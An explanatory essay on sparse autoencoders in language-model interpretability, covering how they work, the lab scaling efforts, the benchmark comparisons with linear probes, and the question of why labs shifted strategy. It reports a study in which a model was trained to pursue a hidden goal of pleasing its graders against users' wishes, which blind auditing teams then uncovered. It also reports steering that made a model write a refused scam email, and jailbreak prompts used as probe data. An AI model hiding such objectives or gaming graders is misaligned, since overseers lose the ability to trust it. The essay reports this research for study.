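# Why AI labs moved away from sparse autoencoders: shared evidence or commercial pressure?

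## What sparse autoencoders do and why many teams adopted them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to study a larger one. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. An SAE rewrites each list as a handful of active entries from a large learned dictionary, and many of those entries match something a person can name, such as a bridge, a bug in a program or flattery. In 2023 and 2024, SAEs became the most popular method for analysing language models in interpretability, the field that explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal workings. Three leading AI developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all invested in them. Since then, several groups have cut back on SAEs or on the wider ambition of reverse-engineering models. The possible explanations are disappointing test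 results, commercial pressure and a growing urgency about safety.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer of the model produces a list of numbers, called activations. In Pythia-70M, a small open model, the list has 512 entries. Much SAE work uses activations from the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers to later ones.

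The natural place to look for meaning is a single neuron, which is roughly one entry in such a list. This sometimes works in image-recognition networks, where researchers have found neurons that reliably detect curves. Neurons in language models are harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

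The leading explanation is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space. A 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are almost at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions if it tolerates a little interference between them, and each neuron then helps represent many of them.

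We can store three colours in only two dimensions, an example that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses. Let red point along (1, 0), and let green and blue point 120 degrees to either side, at (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). We read a colour back by multiplying each stored number by the matching entry in that colour's direction, adding the results, and replacing any negative total with zero.

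If only red is present, the network stores (1, 0). Red reads 1, while green and blue read −0.5, which becomes zero, so the colour is recovered perfectly. If red and green are both present, the stored sum is (0.5, 0.87) and each reads 0.5, so the right colours come back at half strength. If all three are present, they cancel out. The scheme works only when the concepts rarely occur together, a condition known as sparsity. Text mostly meets this condition, since a given sentence involves very few of the things one could write about. The scheme suits rare concepts best, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions of their own.

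Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in toy networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

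Bricken and colleagues tried to train models whose neurons each respond to a single feature, but concluded that ordinary language-model training works against this. They illustrate why with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69, so training favours the neuron that mixes features. The team turned instead to decomposing models after training.

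### How the autoencoder works

If superposition is right, each activation list is a sum of a few directions from a large, unknown set. Recovering that set is an old machine learning problem called dictionary learning, and an SAE is a simple way to approach it. Researchers run the language model over a lot of text, save the activations, and train the SAE on them, leaving the model unchanged.

The SAE has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector *x* into a much wider code *f*, and a decoder rebuilds *x* from the code:

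$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the code is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is its direction, so the decoder simply adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their strengths. A latent that appears to stand for a concept is usually called a feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

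$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases the loss in proportion to latent activity, by a factor λ that the researchers set.

The colour directions can serve as a ready-made dictionary of three latents. Suppose the model produces the activation (2, 0.2), which is mostly red with a little noise, and let λ be 0.4. Three possible codes compare as follows.

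| Code (red, green, blue) | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.12, 0.23, 0) | (2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| (1.8, 0, 0) | (1.8, 0) | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

The first code is exact but uses a second latent to represent the noise. Dropping green adds a small error but reduces the penalty by more, as the designers intended. The third row shows an unwanted side effect called "shrinkage", in which the penalty also favours understating red. This prompted two redesigns. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, removed the penalty and kept only the *k* largest latents for each token, a design called TopK. With *k* = 1, the example gives (2, 0, 0) and a loss of 0.04. Google DeepMind's JumpReLU design, which Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) used in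 *Gemma Scope*, sets any latent below a learned threshold to zero and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size.

The loss does not measure whether a latent is meaningful, so researchers work out what it stands for afterwards by looking at the text that activates it most strongly. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, automated this step with a method from OpenAI. A language model writes a description of the latent, then uses it to predict how active the latent will be on new text. The score is how well these predictions match the latent's actual activity. A low loss does not guarantee a good score. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct its input perfectly with one active latent per token and reveal no structure.

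### Probes, steering and circuits

A linear probe is the simplest alternative to an SAE. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher labels examples of harmful and harmless requests, records the model's activations on them, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Probes take little compute, but each needs its own labelled data, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) notes that they detect correlations, which the model may not use. The case for SAEs was largely that one training run, though it takes a lot of compute, yields millions of latents without labelled data, including some that nobody would have thought to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a latent for inner conflict that became active when a model falsely claimed to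 have forgotten a word. The team also built a few probes from the same handful of examples they had used to find their latents. They could interpret none of the probe directions, and most failed to change the model's behaviour as expected. This was a weak test, because probes are normally trained on far more data, and the team wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the SAE's advantage mattered in practice.

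Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it runs. Templeton and colleagues fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest natural value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic put a version of this steered model online for 24 hours as a demonstration. When the researchers turned up a latent for scam emails, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write. These experiments show that a latent influences what the model does, rather than merely accompanying certain words. They do not show that SAEs are the best source of steering directions. Researchers can also find a direction by subtracting the activations for one set of examples from those for another, and Templeton and colleagues did not rigorously compare the two approaches.

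A circuit is a set of features, and the causal connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour. Cunningham and colleagues traced one by taking a latent that predicts a closing parenthesis and finding the latents in earlier layers that activate it. In another test, they used sentences in which Alice gives a snack to Bob, and swapped in latent values from a version with a different name. They needed fewer swaps to change the model's answer than when they used directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method. Ambitious interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer a model's mechanisms completely or nearly so, requires finding circuits as well as a dictionary of features.

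### From small models to commercial ones, 2023–2024

Two papers in autumn 2023 prompted many teams to adopt SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues worked outside the large companies, at EleutherAI, the MATS training programme, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and Apollo Research. Using mainly Pythia models, they found that SAE latents scored as more interpretable than neurons, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, although the advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last. Weeks later, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on 8 billion activations to decompose the 512 neurons of a one-layer model into dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features. They had tried more powerful dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the SAE, partly because it scales to very large datasets and partly because they worried that a stronger algorithm might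 recover information the model itself cannot access. They hoped a good dictionary would let researchers watch for a chosen feature, change behaviour predictably and show which properties of the data a network relies on.

Many doubted that the method would scale from a one-layer model to a commercial one. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. For 82% of the features they checked in the smallest dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so inspecting neurons would have missed these features. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were "dead", meaning that they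 never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Anthropic hoped to use the features to monitor models for deception, steer them towards better behaviour, remove dangerous knowledge, and look for problems that remained after ordinary safety training. It warned that finding a full set of features would take far more computation than training the model had.

OpenAI followed in June with a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens. Gao and colleagues cut the share of dead latents to 7%. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, its predictions dropped to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. OpenAI said in its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), that it planned to test the features for monitoring and steering its frontier models, and that complete coverage might require billions or trillions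 of features.

In August, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 400 SAEs for Gemma 2, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. The SAEs covered every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. Their dictionaries ranged from about 16,000 to a million latents, with more than 30 million in all. Training them took over a fifth of the computation used for GPT-3, more than most universities could manage, and the team wanted to remove that barrier for other researchers. In the longer term, it hoped to fix hallucinations, debug unexpected behaviour and prevent deception by autonomous agents. A second release in 2025 covered the whole Gemma 3 family, as *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes.

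Teams adopted SAEs quickly partly because training them was a familiar kind of problem. At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the training loss fell along a smooth curve as computation grew, just as it does for language models. Companies that were already good at scaling neural networks could apply the same skill to understanding them, and Anthropic reported that its engineering experience had carried over. Teams also had few attractive alternatives for finding concepts that they had not specified in advance. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues, a group that included researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the start-up Goodfire and several universities, described sparse dictionary learning as the most popular family of methods for finding such concepts.

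The teams that adopted sparse autoencoders knew the technique had weaknesses. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had no principled way to tell whether a dictionary was good, DeepMind's called the technique immature, and OpenAI's published the figure for lost performance. These weaknesses were public while investment was still rising, so they cannot by themselves explain why groups later pulled back. Either the evidence or what the groups needed from the technique must have changed.

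These teams had different needs from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to the models they study. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with large revenues from advertising and cloud computing. Goodfire sells interpretability itself, while academic and non-profit groups have no model to sell. All of them could use the same method and read the same papers, so it is useful to compare whether groups with such different sources of income later changed course in the same way.

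## What tests of sparse autoencoders found

Until late 2024, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations and how readable their latents were. Neither measure shows whether an SAE is useful. Several groups then began testing SAEs on practical problems, called downstream tasks, and comparing them with simpler methods, called baselines. Most of the results came out publicly between January and March 2025, so every lab could read them. SAEs usually did worse than the baselines when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for. They did better at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, although simpler methods sometimes did this too.

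### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment to help decide whether SAEs deserved further work. They reasoned that if SAEs could eventually help with a problem as hard as catching a deceptive model, they should already do something useful that other methods could not easily do. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in users' requests, using test data that differed from the training data.

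Researchers expected SAEs to help probes generalize. A linear probe uses every activation, so it can rely on accidental patterns in its training set, such as formatting. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this. If the latents match real concepts, the probe should pick out the relevant ones and keep working on new data.

The team built a training set of 4,046 prompts from a public collection of harmful requests and another of harmless instructions. It disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. It also placed harmful-looking text inside innocent tasks, such as counting the words in a passage. The 3,850 prompts in the main test came from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that the probes had not been trained on. A request counted as harmful whether or not the jailbreak worked.

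The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A linear probe on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model scored 1.0 on data like its training set and 0.999 on the changed data. The best single latent could not fit the training set. Probes that combined about 20 latents fit it and handled new prompts of the same kind, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the changed data, where the team had predicted they would do better. The team suspected that its SAEs had seen too little chat during training, so it trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

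In a second comparison, the team no longer restricted the probe to a few latents. They fitted an ordinary linear probe to the SAE's reconstruction of the activations instead of the activations themselves. AUROC was 0.002 lower on familiar data and 0.048 lower on the changed data. The reconstruction had evidently lost information that the probe needed to generalise.

Smith and colleagues considered four explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts poorly, or it may have missed some of them. It may also represent misleading patterns just as well as meaningful ones, so that making a probe sparse would not steer it toward the meaningful ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true. Better training might fix poorly learned or missing concepts,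 so the experiment does not show that the whole approach is flawed.

The SAEs also helped in a way the scores do not reflect. While preparing the data, the team noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and similar giveaways before training any probes, and doing so probably made the linear probe look better.

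Smith and colleagues tested one concept in one model, and wrote that their result would not have been enough by itself to make them change direction. They gave SAEs lower priority because other groups were reporting similar failures. Farrell and colleagues had found in 2024 that SAEs were worse than existing methods at removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model, and Apollo Research had found that linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes.

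### A wider test with stronger baselines

The broadest of these other studies, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), came out a month earlier. It collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence logically follows from another. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and the DeepMind experiment, so the two are not fully independent.

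For each task, the researchers found the latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a simple classifier on the top 16 or 128. They compared it with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including a small neural network and logistic regression, a common kind of linear probe.

Their main comparison simulates someone who does not know in advance which method will work best. This person tries them all, keeps the one that does best on validation examples, and then measures it on fresh test examples. The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final score. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score was slightly lower than without SAE probes.

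SAEs had a better chance of helping in difficult conditions, where a good set of ready-made concepts should make up for poor data. The researchers tested training sets with as few as two examples, and others in which one class was up to 19 times as common as the other. Adding SAE probes did not improve results on average in either case. When they flipped up to half of the labels and compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, the SAE probe did no better. On eight tasks where the test data differed from the training data, logistic regression generally did better.

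In one of those eight tasks, a latent turned out to be narrower than its description suggested. It was described as detecting mentions of living rooms, and it scored 0.99 at spotting the phrase "living room" in English. When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

The study's results also depended heavily on the quality of the baseline. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic had reported that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting biology-related misuse. Their classifiers used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the whole-prompt version on 60 tasks, the share of tasks on which SAEs did better rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then built a linear probe that also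 used the whole prompt, learning how much weight to give each token. The SAEs' share fell to 8.7%, which showed that most of the apparent gain had come from comparing them with a weaker probe.

As at DeepMind, latents were useful for checking data. One latent in the largest dictionary responded to ungrammatical sentences, and it often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When 1,000 of the sentences were relabelled by a vote of three language models, about a quarter of the labels changed. On those sentences, the latent was much more accurate than a linear probe, which had been trained on the faulty labels. But the probe could also help find the mistakes, because many of the sentences it classified differently from the dataset were mislabelled too.

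Kantamneni and colleagues noted that probing is only a proxy for usefulness, and that even a list of the concepts a model really uses might not help a classifier much. They did not present their result as a judgment on SAEs in general.

### Steering, and the problem of labels

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) tested both concept detection and steering. It covers 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in each of two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the automatic descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept. Methods that learn from labelled data could train on these examples, while the SAE relied on the latent whose description had supplied the concept.

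To score steering, another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three points: whether it included the concept (*c*), followed the instruction (*i*) and read fluently (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

which punishes a weak result on any one point. A response rated 1 for the concept and 2 for the rest scores 1.5, and a zero on any point makes the whole score zero. The averages across the four layers were as follows.

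| Method | Uses labelled examples | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | Yes | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | Yes | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | Yes | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
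| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | Yes | 0.914 | – |

The SAE's detection score depended heavily on how the researchers chose the latent. When they ignored the descriptions and used labelled examples to find the best latent, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the SAE often contained a suitable latent, but its description didn't match the concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor automatic descriptions explain part of the result. But the improved score barely beats that of a classifier that only counts words, and choosing latents this way requires labels, so the SAE loses its main advantage of not needing them.

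The methods ranked differently on steering than on detection. Asking the model in plain words worked best. The linear probe, one of the best detectors, steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept is not always good for steering towards it. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE latent did not improve steering.

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) offered what they call a "partial rebuttal" in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched latents in the larger Gemma model with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. For each forum, they kept the 50 best matches, favouring latents with a clear effect on the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each. On several forums, the SAE steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting.

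This shows that SAEs contain much better steering directions than the 2025 scores suggested. But the comparison favors SAEs, because Jørgensen and Hansen started from the concepts that their latents matched best, while Wu and colleagues sampled concepts from the full list. Prompting also did better on the simpler tags, so some of the concepts were probably easier. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept may not find a good latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen regard steering with latents as a form of "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it more useful in research than in products.

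### Whether new designs were improving

A lab could have accepted all these results and still expected better SAEs to reverse them. In March 2025, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues provided a way to check this with *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight measures, covering reconstruction, readability, concept detection and how cleanly each SAE separates one concept from another.

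Most earlier work had tried to rebuild activations more accurately with the same number of active latents. Karvonen and colleagues found that improving this did not reliably improve results on the other measures. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific concepts at several levels at once, rebuilt activations slightly less accurately than the leading designs but did best on five of the eight measures at normal levels of sparsity.

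As the tested dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and readability improved, but most designs became worse at isolating concepts. Matryoshka autoencoders were the main exception. Anthropic and OpenAI had been encouraged that training loss fell smoothly as they used more computation, but this result suggests that loss can fall while autoencoders get worse at what users need. The tested dictionaries were much smaller than the companies' own, though, so the trend may not continue at millions of latents.

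Some of the benchmark's measures turned out to be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On one measure of concept separation, the scores varied by 23% of their average. Two measures, at their largest setting, gave SAEs lower scores the longer they trained. One of these two had supplied some of the clearest evidence for Matryoshka. That evidence is now weaker, although Matryoshka also did well on more reliable measures.

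Chanin compared four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed in a single setting, and could tell them apart with confidence on only seven of 34 measures. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable measure of quality was based on the 113 datasets of Kantamneni and colleagues. So for several years, researchers who made small changes to SAEs often had no dependable way to tell whether the changes were improvements.

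### Whether latents are the model's own concepts

Poor results on practical tasks would matter less if SAEs revealed the concepts a model actually uses. Ambitious interpretability depends on this, because a list of those concepts could be the starting point for reverse-engineering the model. Researchers have tested in several ways whether SAEs find these concepts.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random starting values. If each model had one correct list of concepts, and SAEs could find it, the dictionaries should have been nearly identical. In one test on Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared. The TopK design was less consistent than the original design with a sparsity penalty. These results mean that no single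 dictionary is the complete list, but the unshared latents could still be meaningful. Two dictionaries could each capture a different part of a much larger set of real concepts, which would fit OpenAI's estimate that full coverage might take billions of latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of different sizes. Some latents in a larger SAE captured information that a smaller one had missed, while others were finer versions of latents the smaller one already had. They also trained an SAE on the directions in another SAE's dictionary and found that many of those directions could be broken down further. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". These results suggest that no dictionary size produces latents that can't be divided further,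 and that the right level of detail depends on the researcher's question.

Another problem, feature absorption, comes from the training objective itself. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and other colleagues had described it in 2024 in *A is for Absorption*. It arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents "mammal" as the direction **m** and "pig" as the direction **p**, each of length 1 and at right angles, so that text about a pig produces the activation **m** + **p**. An SAE with a latent for each concept needs both at strength 1, so with λ at 0.4 the penalty is 0.8. If the pig latent instead points along **m** + **p**, it can reconstruct the activation alone at strength √2, and the penalty falls to about 0.57. Reconstruction is perfect either way, so training favours the second solution for its lower penalty.

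The mammal latent then does not activate when the text is about pigs. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that activates on 95% of them but misses an arbitrary 5%. An alarm based on such a latent would have gaps that the latent's description does not reveal. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders reduce the problem considerably, so it may be at least partly fixable.

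Researchers have also questioned the automated scores that had made latents look meaningful. These scores measure how well a description of a latent predicts its activity. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A random model has learned nothing about language, so its latents should not stand for learned concepts. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but in the smallest models the trained version did better, as Bricken and colleagues had found with their one-layer model in 2023.

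Patterns in how words recur in text may explain the high scores. Even a random network passes some of these patterns on to its activations, where an SAE can find them. A latent that responds only to one particular word is easy to describe and predict, so it gets a high score even though the model has done nothing interesting with the word.

Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They state that their result does not mean SAEs fail to learn meaningful features from real models, though it is easy to read it as proof that SAEs find patterns in noise. They found that latents from trained models became less tied to single words in later layers, while latents from random models did not. They criticize the average score because it missed this difference.

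*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) describes an experiment that randomised part of the SAE instead of the model. Either the encoder or the decoder kept its random starting values throughout training. Probes built from five latents did only 3–8% worse with these partly random SAEs than with fully trained ones. Another version, whose decoder directions could move slightly from their starting points, reconstructed activations about as well as a normal SAE, and sometimes better. A good score on these measures is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own directions.

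### Finding what nobody specified

In all the detection and steering tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for, but the original case for SAEs was that they might reveal something unexpected. The best-known test of this is in Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). One group of researchers trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of doing whatever it believed the automated graders in its training would reward, even when users would not want this. Four other teams, who did not know the goal, then tried to discover it.

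Three teams succeeded. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and their methods included SAEs, searches of the training data and conversations designed to expose the problem. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. SAEs can therefore contribute to a realistic investigation in which nobody has labelled examples of the problem, but the result doesn't establish that they were necessary, because the successful teams also had other tools.

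Sam Marks, who led the work at Anthropic, later pointed out that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning without looking inside the model, also worked well in the audit. This weakens the case for SAEs. Marks thought it showed that understanding the training data was easier than the team had realised. The hidden goal had come from that data, so an investigator could find it there. Investigators would not have this option if they could not search the data, or if the bad behaviour had no obvious source in it, and the exercise did not test either case.

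In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (June 2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argued that SAEs' failures at detection and steering do not conflict with their successes at exploration, because the tasks are different. If researchers can name a concept, they can usually collect examples of it and train a probe directly, so an SAE only adds a step at which information can be lost. If they cannot name it, they have nothing to train a probe on, but an SAE can give them a list of candidates to examine. For example, a social scientist might use one to learn which features of a headline attract readers.

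The argument fits most of the evidence. The question-mark latent at DeepMind and the grammar latent that Kantamneni and colleagues found were both surprises. But researchers have run fewer careful comparisons for discovery than for detection, and in those they did run, the SAE's advantage often shrank. For instance, Kantamneni and colleagues used a latent to find that AI-written text in one dataset tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. They then reached the same conclusion by running a linear probe over millions of words and looking at where it responded most strongly. The practical advantage of SAEs may be speed, since Smith and colleagues thought they could have found their own data problems without SAEs, given more time.

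Marks sees a further use for sparse autoencoders when researchers know about a problem but lack the data to separate it from what they want the model to learn. For example, a classifier trained to recognise professions from biographies in which all the doctors are men and all the nurses are women may learn gender instead, and the data has no examples that would expose the mistake. In 2024, Marks and other colleagues dealt with such a problem by finding the latents that responded to gender and switching them off. Other researchers later found that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he thought, but argued that the method could still help where no such shortcut exists. A critic in the same discussion doubted that such cases are common, since people willing to put so much effort into interpretability could collect better data instead.

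### The dispute over the DeepMind experiment

Marks also challenged DeepMind's reading of its own experiment. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalise no better than a linear probe that uses the full activations. In his view, the experiment had tested whether classifiers work better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He called that question worthwhile, but thought that answering it reveals little about how well SAEs decompose activations.

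He added that a linear probe used purely as a classifier explains nothing about the model. When it beats an SAE, the task may not need interpretability at all. This distinction helps explain what the labs did next, because a lab that blames SAEs should look for a better way to interpret models, while a lab that blames interpretability should move its researchers to something else.

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the experiment was only one of his reasons, along with failures on other tasks, known flaws such as absorption and missing features, and the narrowness of the successes. He argued that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, it should not be so hard to find uses for them. He would have accepted an SAE that came close to the linear probe, but he thought a large gap suggested that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He acknowledged that members of his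 team disagreed about how much weight the experiment deserved.

Marks is right about the probes built from a few latents, and the DeepMind team partly conceded this in its original post, saying it was unsure whether even an ideal SAE should win. His objection does not apply to the other comparison, where a linear probe had access to the full reconstruction and did not have to rely on a few concepts. It still lost 0.048 of AUROC on the changed data. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction should count against SAEs specifically.

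He also proposed a fairer test, in which a person reads the descriptions of the latents and removes the latents that look misleading. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar on three tasks, using a language model to choose which latents to remove. On two of the tasks, removing suspect latents raised the score on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than the probes had lost when the data changed. The experiment is too small to be conclusive, but it shows no sign of a large hidden advantage.

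The discussion also showed that people had wanted different things from SAEs. Marks had never expected a complete and precise account of a model, and thought a rough one could be useful. He realised that many others had hoped to list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous, and he agreed that they had good reason to be disappointed.

### What is settled and what remains open

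An SAE is a poor first choice for detecting or steering a concept that researchers can name and illustrate with examples. A linear probe takes less compute and is usually more accurate, and prompting is better for steering. Studies by different teams found this across more than a hundred tasks, and the 2026 work on steering narrowed the gap between SAEs and prompting but did not close it. The tests also show that today's SAEs do not give a complete or unique list of a model's concepts.

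The value of SAEs for discovery is less certain, because few studies have compared them with a good search tool or a careful reading of the data. It is also unclear how many of their flaws are permanent, since the modest change in Matryoshka SAEs can reduce one of them. Most of the negative results on detection and steering come from open models with no more than 9 billion parameters, while the companies were making decisions about much larger ones.

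The dates of these results limit what each group could have known when it changed course.

| Date | Work | Main result for SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues | General latents develop hidden gaps |
| October 2024 | Anthropic's biology classifiers | Slight advantage over linear probes |
| January 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Far behind baselines at detection and steering |
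| January 2025 | Paulo and Belrose | Different random seeds give different latents |
| January 2025 | Heap and colleagues | Readability scores can be similar for random models |
| February 2025 | Leask and colleagues | Latents often split into smaller parts |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues | No overall gain on 113 tasks |
| March 2025 | Karvonen and colleagues | Better reconstruction does not ensure usefulness |
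| March 2025 | Anthropic's auditing exercise | SAEs help to uncover a hidden goal |
| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues | Linear probes win at detecting harmful intent |
| June 2025 | Peng and colleagues | Case for discovery over detection |
| February 2026 | *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* | Partly random SAEs score nearly as well |
| May 2026 | Jørgensen and Hansen | Well-chosen latents steer about as well as LoRA |
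| May 2026 | Chanin | Several common quality measures are unreliable |

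## What each explanation predicts and how to score the evidence

By the spring of 2025 every lab could read the main test results, but a lab could still have changed course for another reason. To judge the reason, we need to know exactly what changed, what each explanation predicts, and how to tell strong evidence from weak. Political scientists face the same problem when they explain a single event, such as a war, and have no large sample to analyse. In a method called process tracing, they look for facts that are likely if one explanation is true and unlikely if the others are.

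### Describing what changed

A group can move away from SAEs at three levels. It can change its tool, for example by switching to linear probes. It can change its goal, for example by giving up on reverse-engineering whole models. Or it can change how it uses its results, for example by building product monitors instead of writing papers about how models work. A dated change at any of these levels counts as a pivot.

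A group can change one level without changing the others. Google DeepMind's team changed its tool in March 2025, when it gave SAEs lower priority. In December it announced a change of goal in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing work by its measured use on present safety problems. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change of goal at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic kept developing SAEs while its goal was changing. In June 2026, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) called them a valuable tool and presented a new variety.

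The test results are mainly evidence about sparse autoencoders, since a lab could accept the results and still pursue full reverse-engineering by another method. Explaining a lab's change of goal by these results requires further evidence, such as evidence that the lab had come to doubt the other methods too.

At each level, what a group says should be recorded separately from what it does.

| Level | What the group says | What the group does |
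|---|---|---|
| Tool | Its reasons for keeping or dropping SAEs | Trains or releases new SAEs, or uses other methods in new papers |
| Goal | Its research agenda | Assigns staff and papers to full reverse-engineering, or to narrower problems |
| Use | Its claims about audits, monitors and products | Relies on interpretability in release decisions or live systems |

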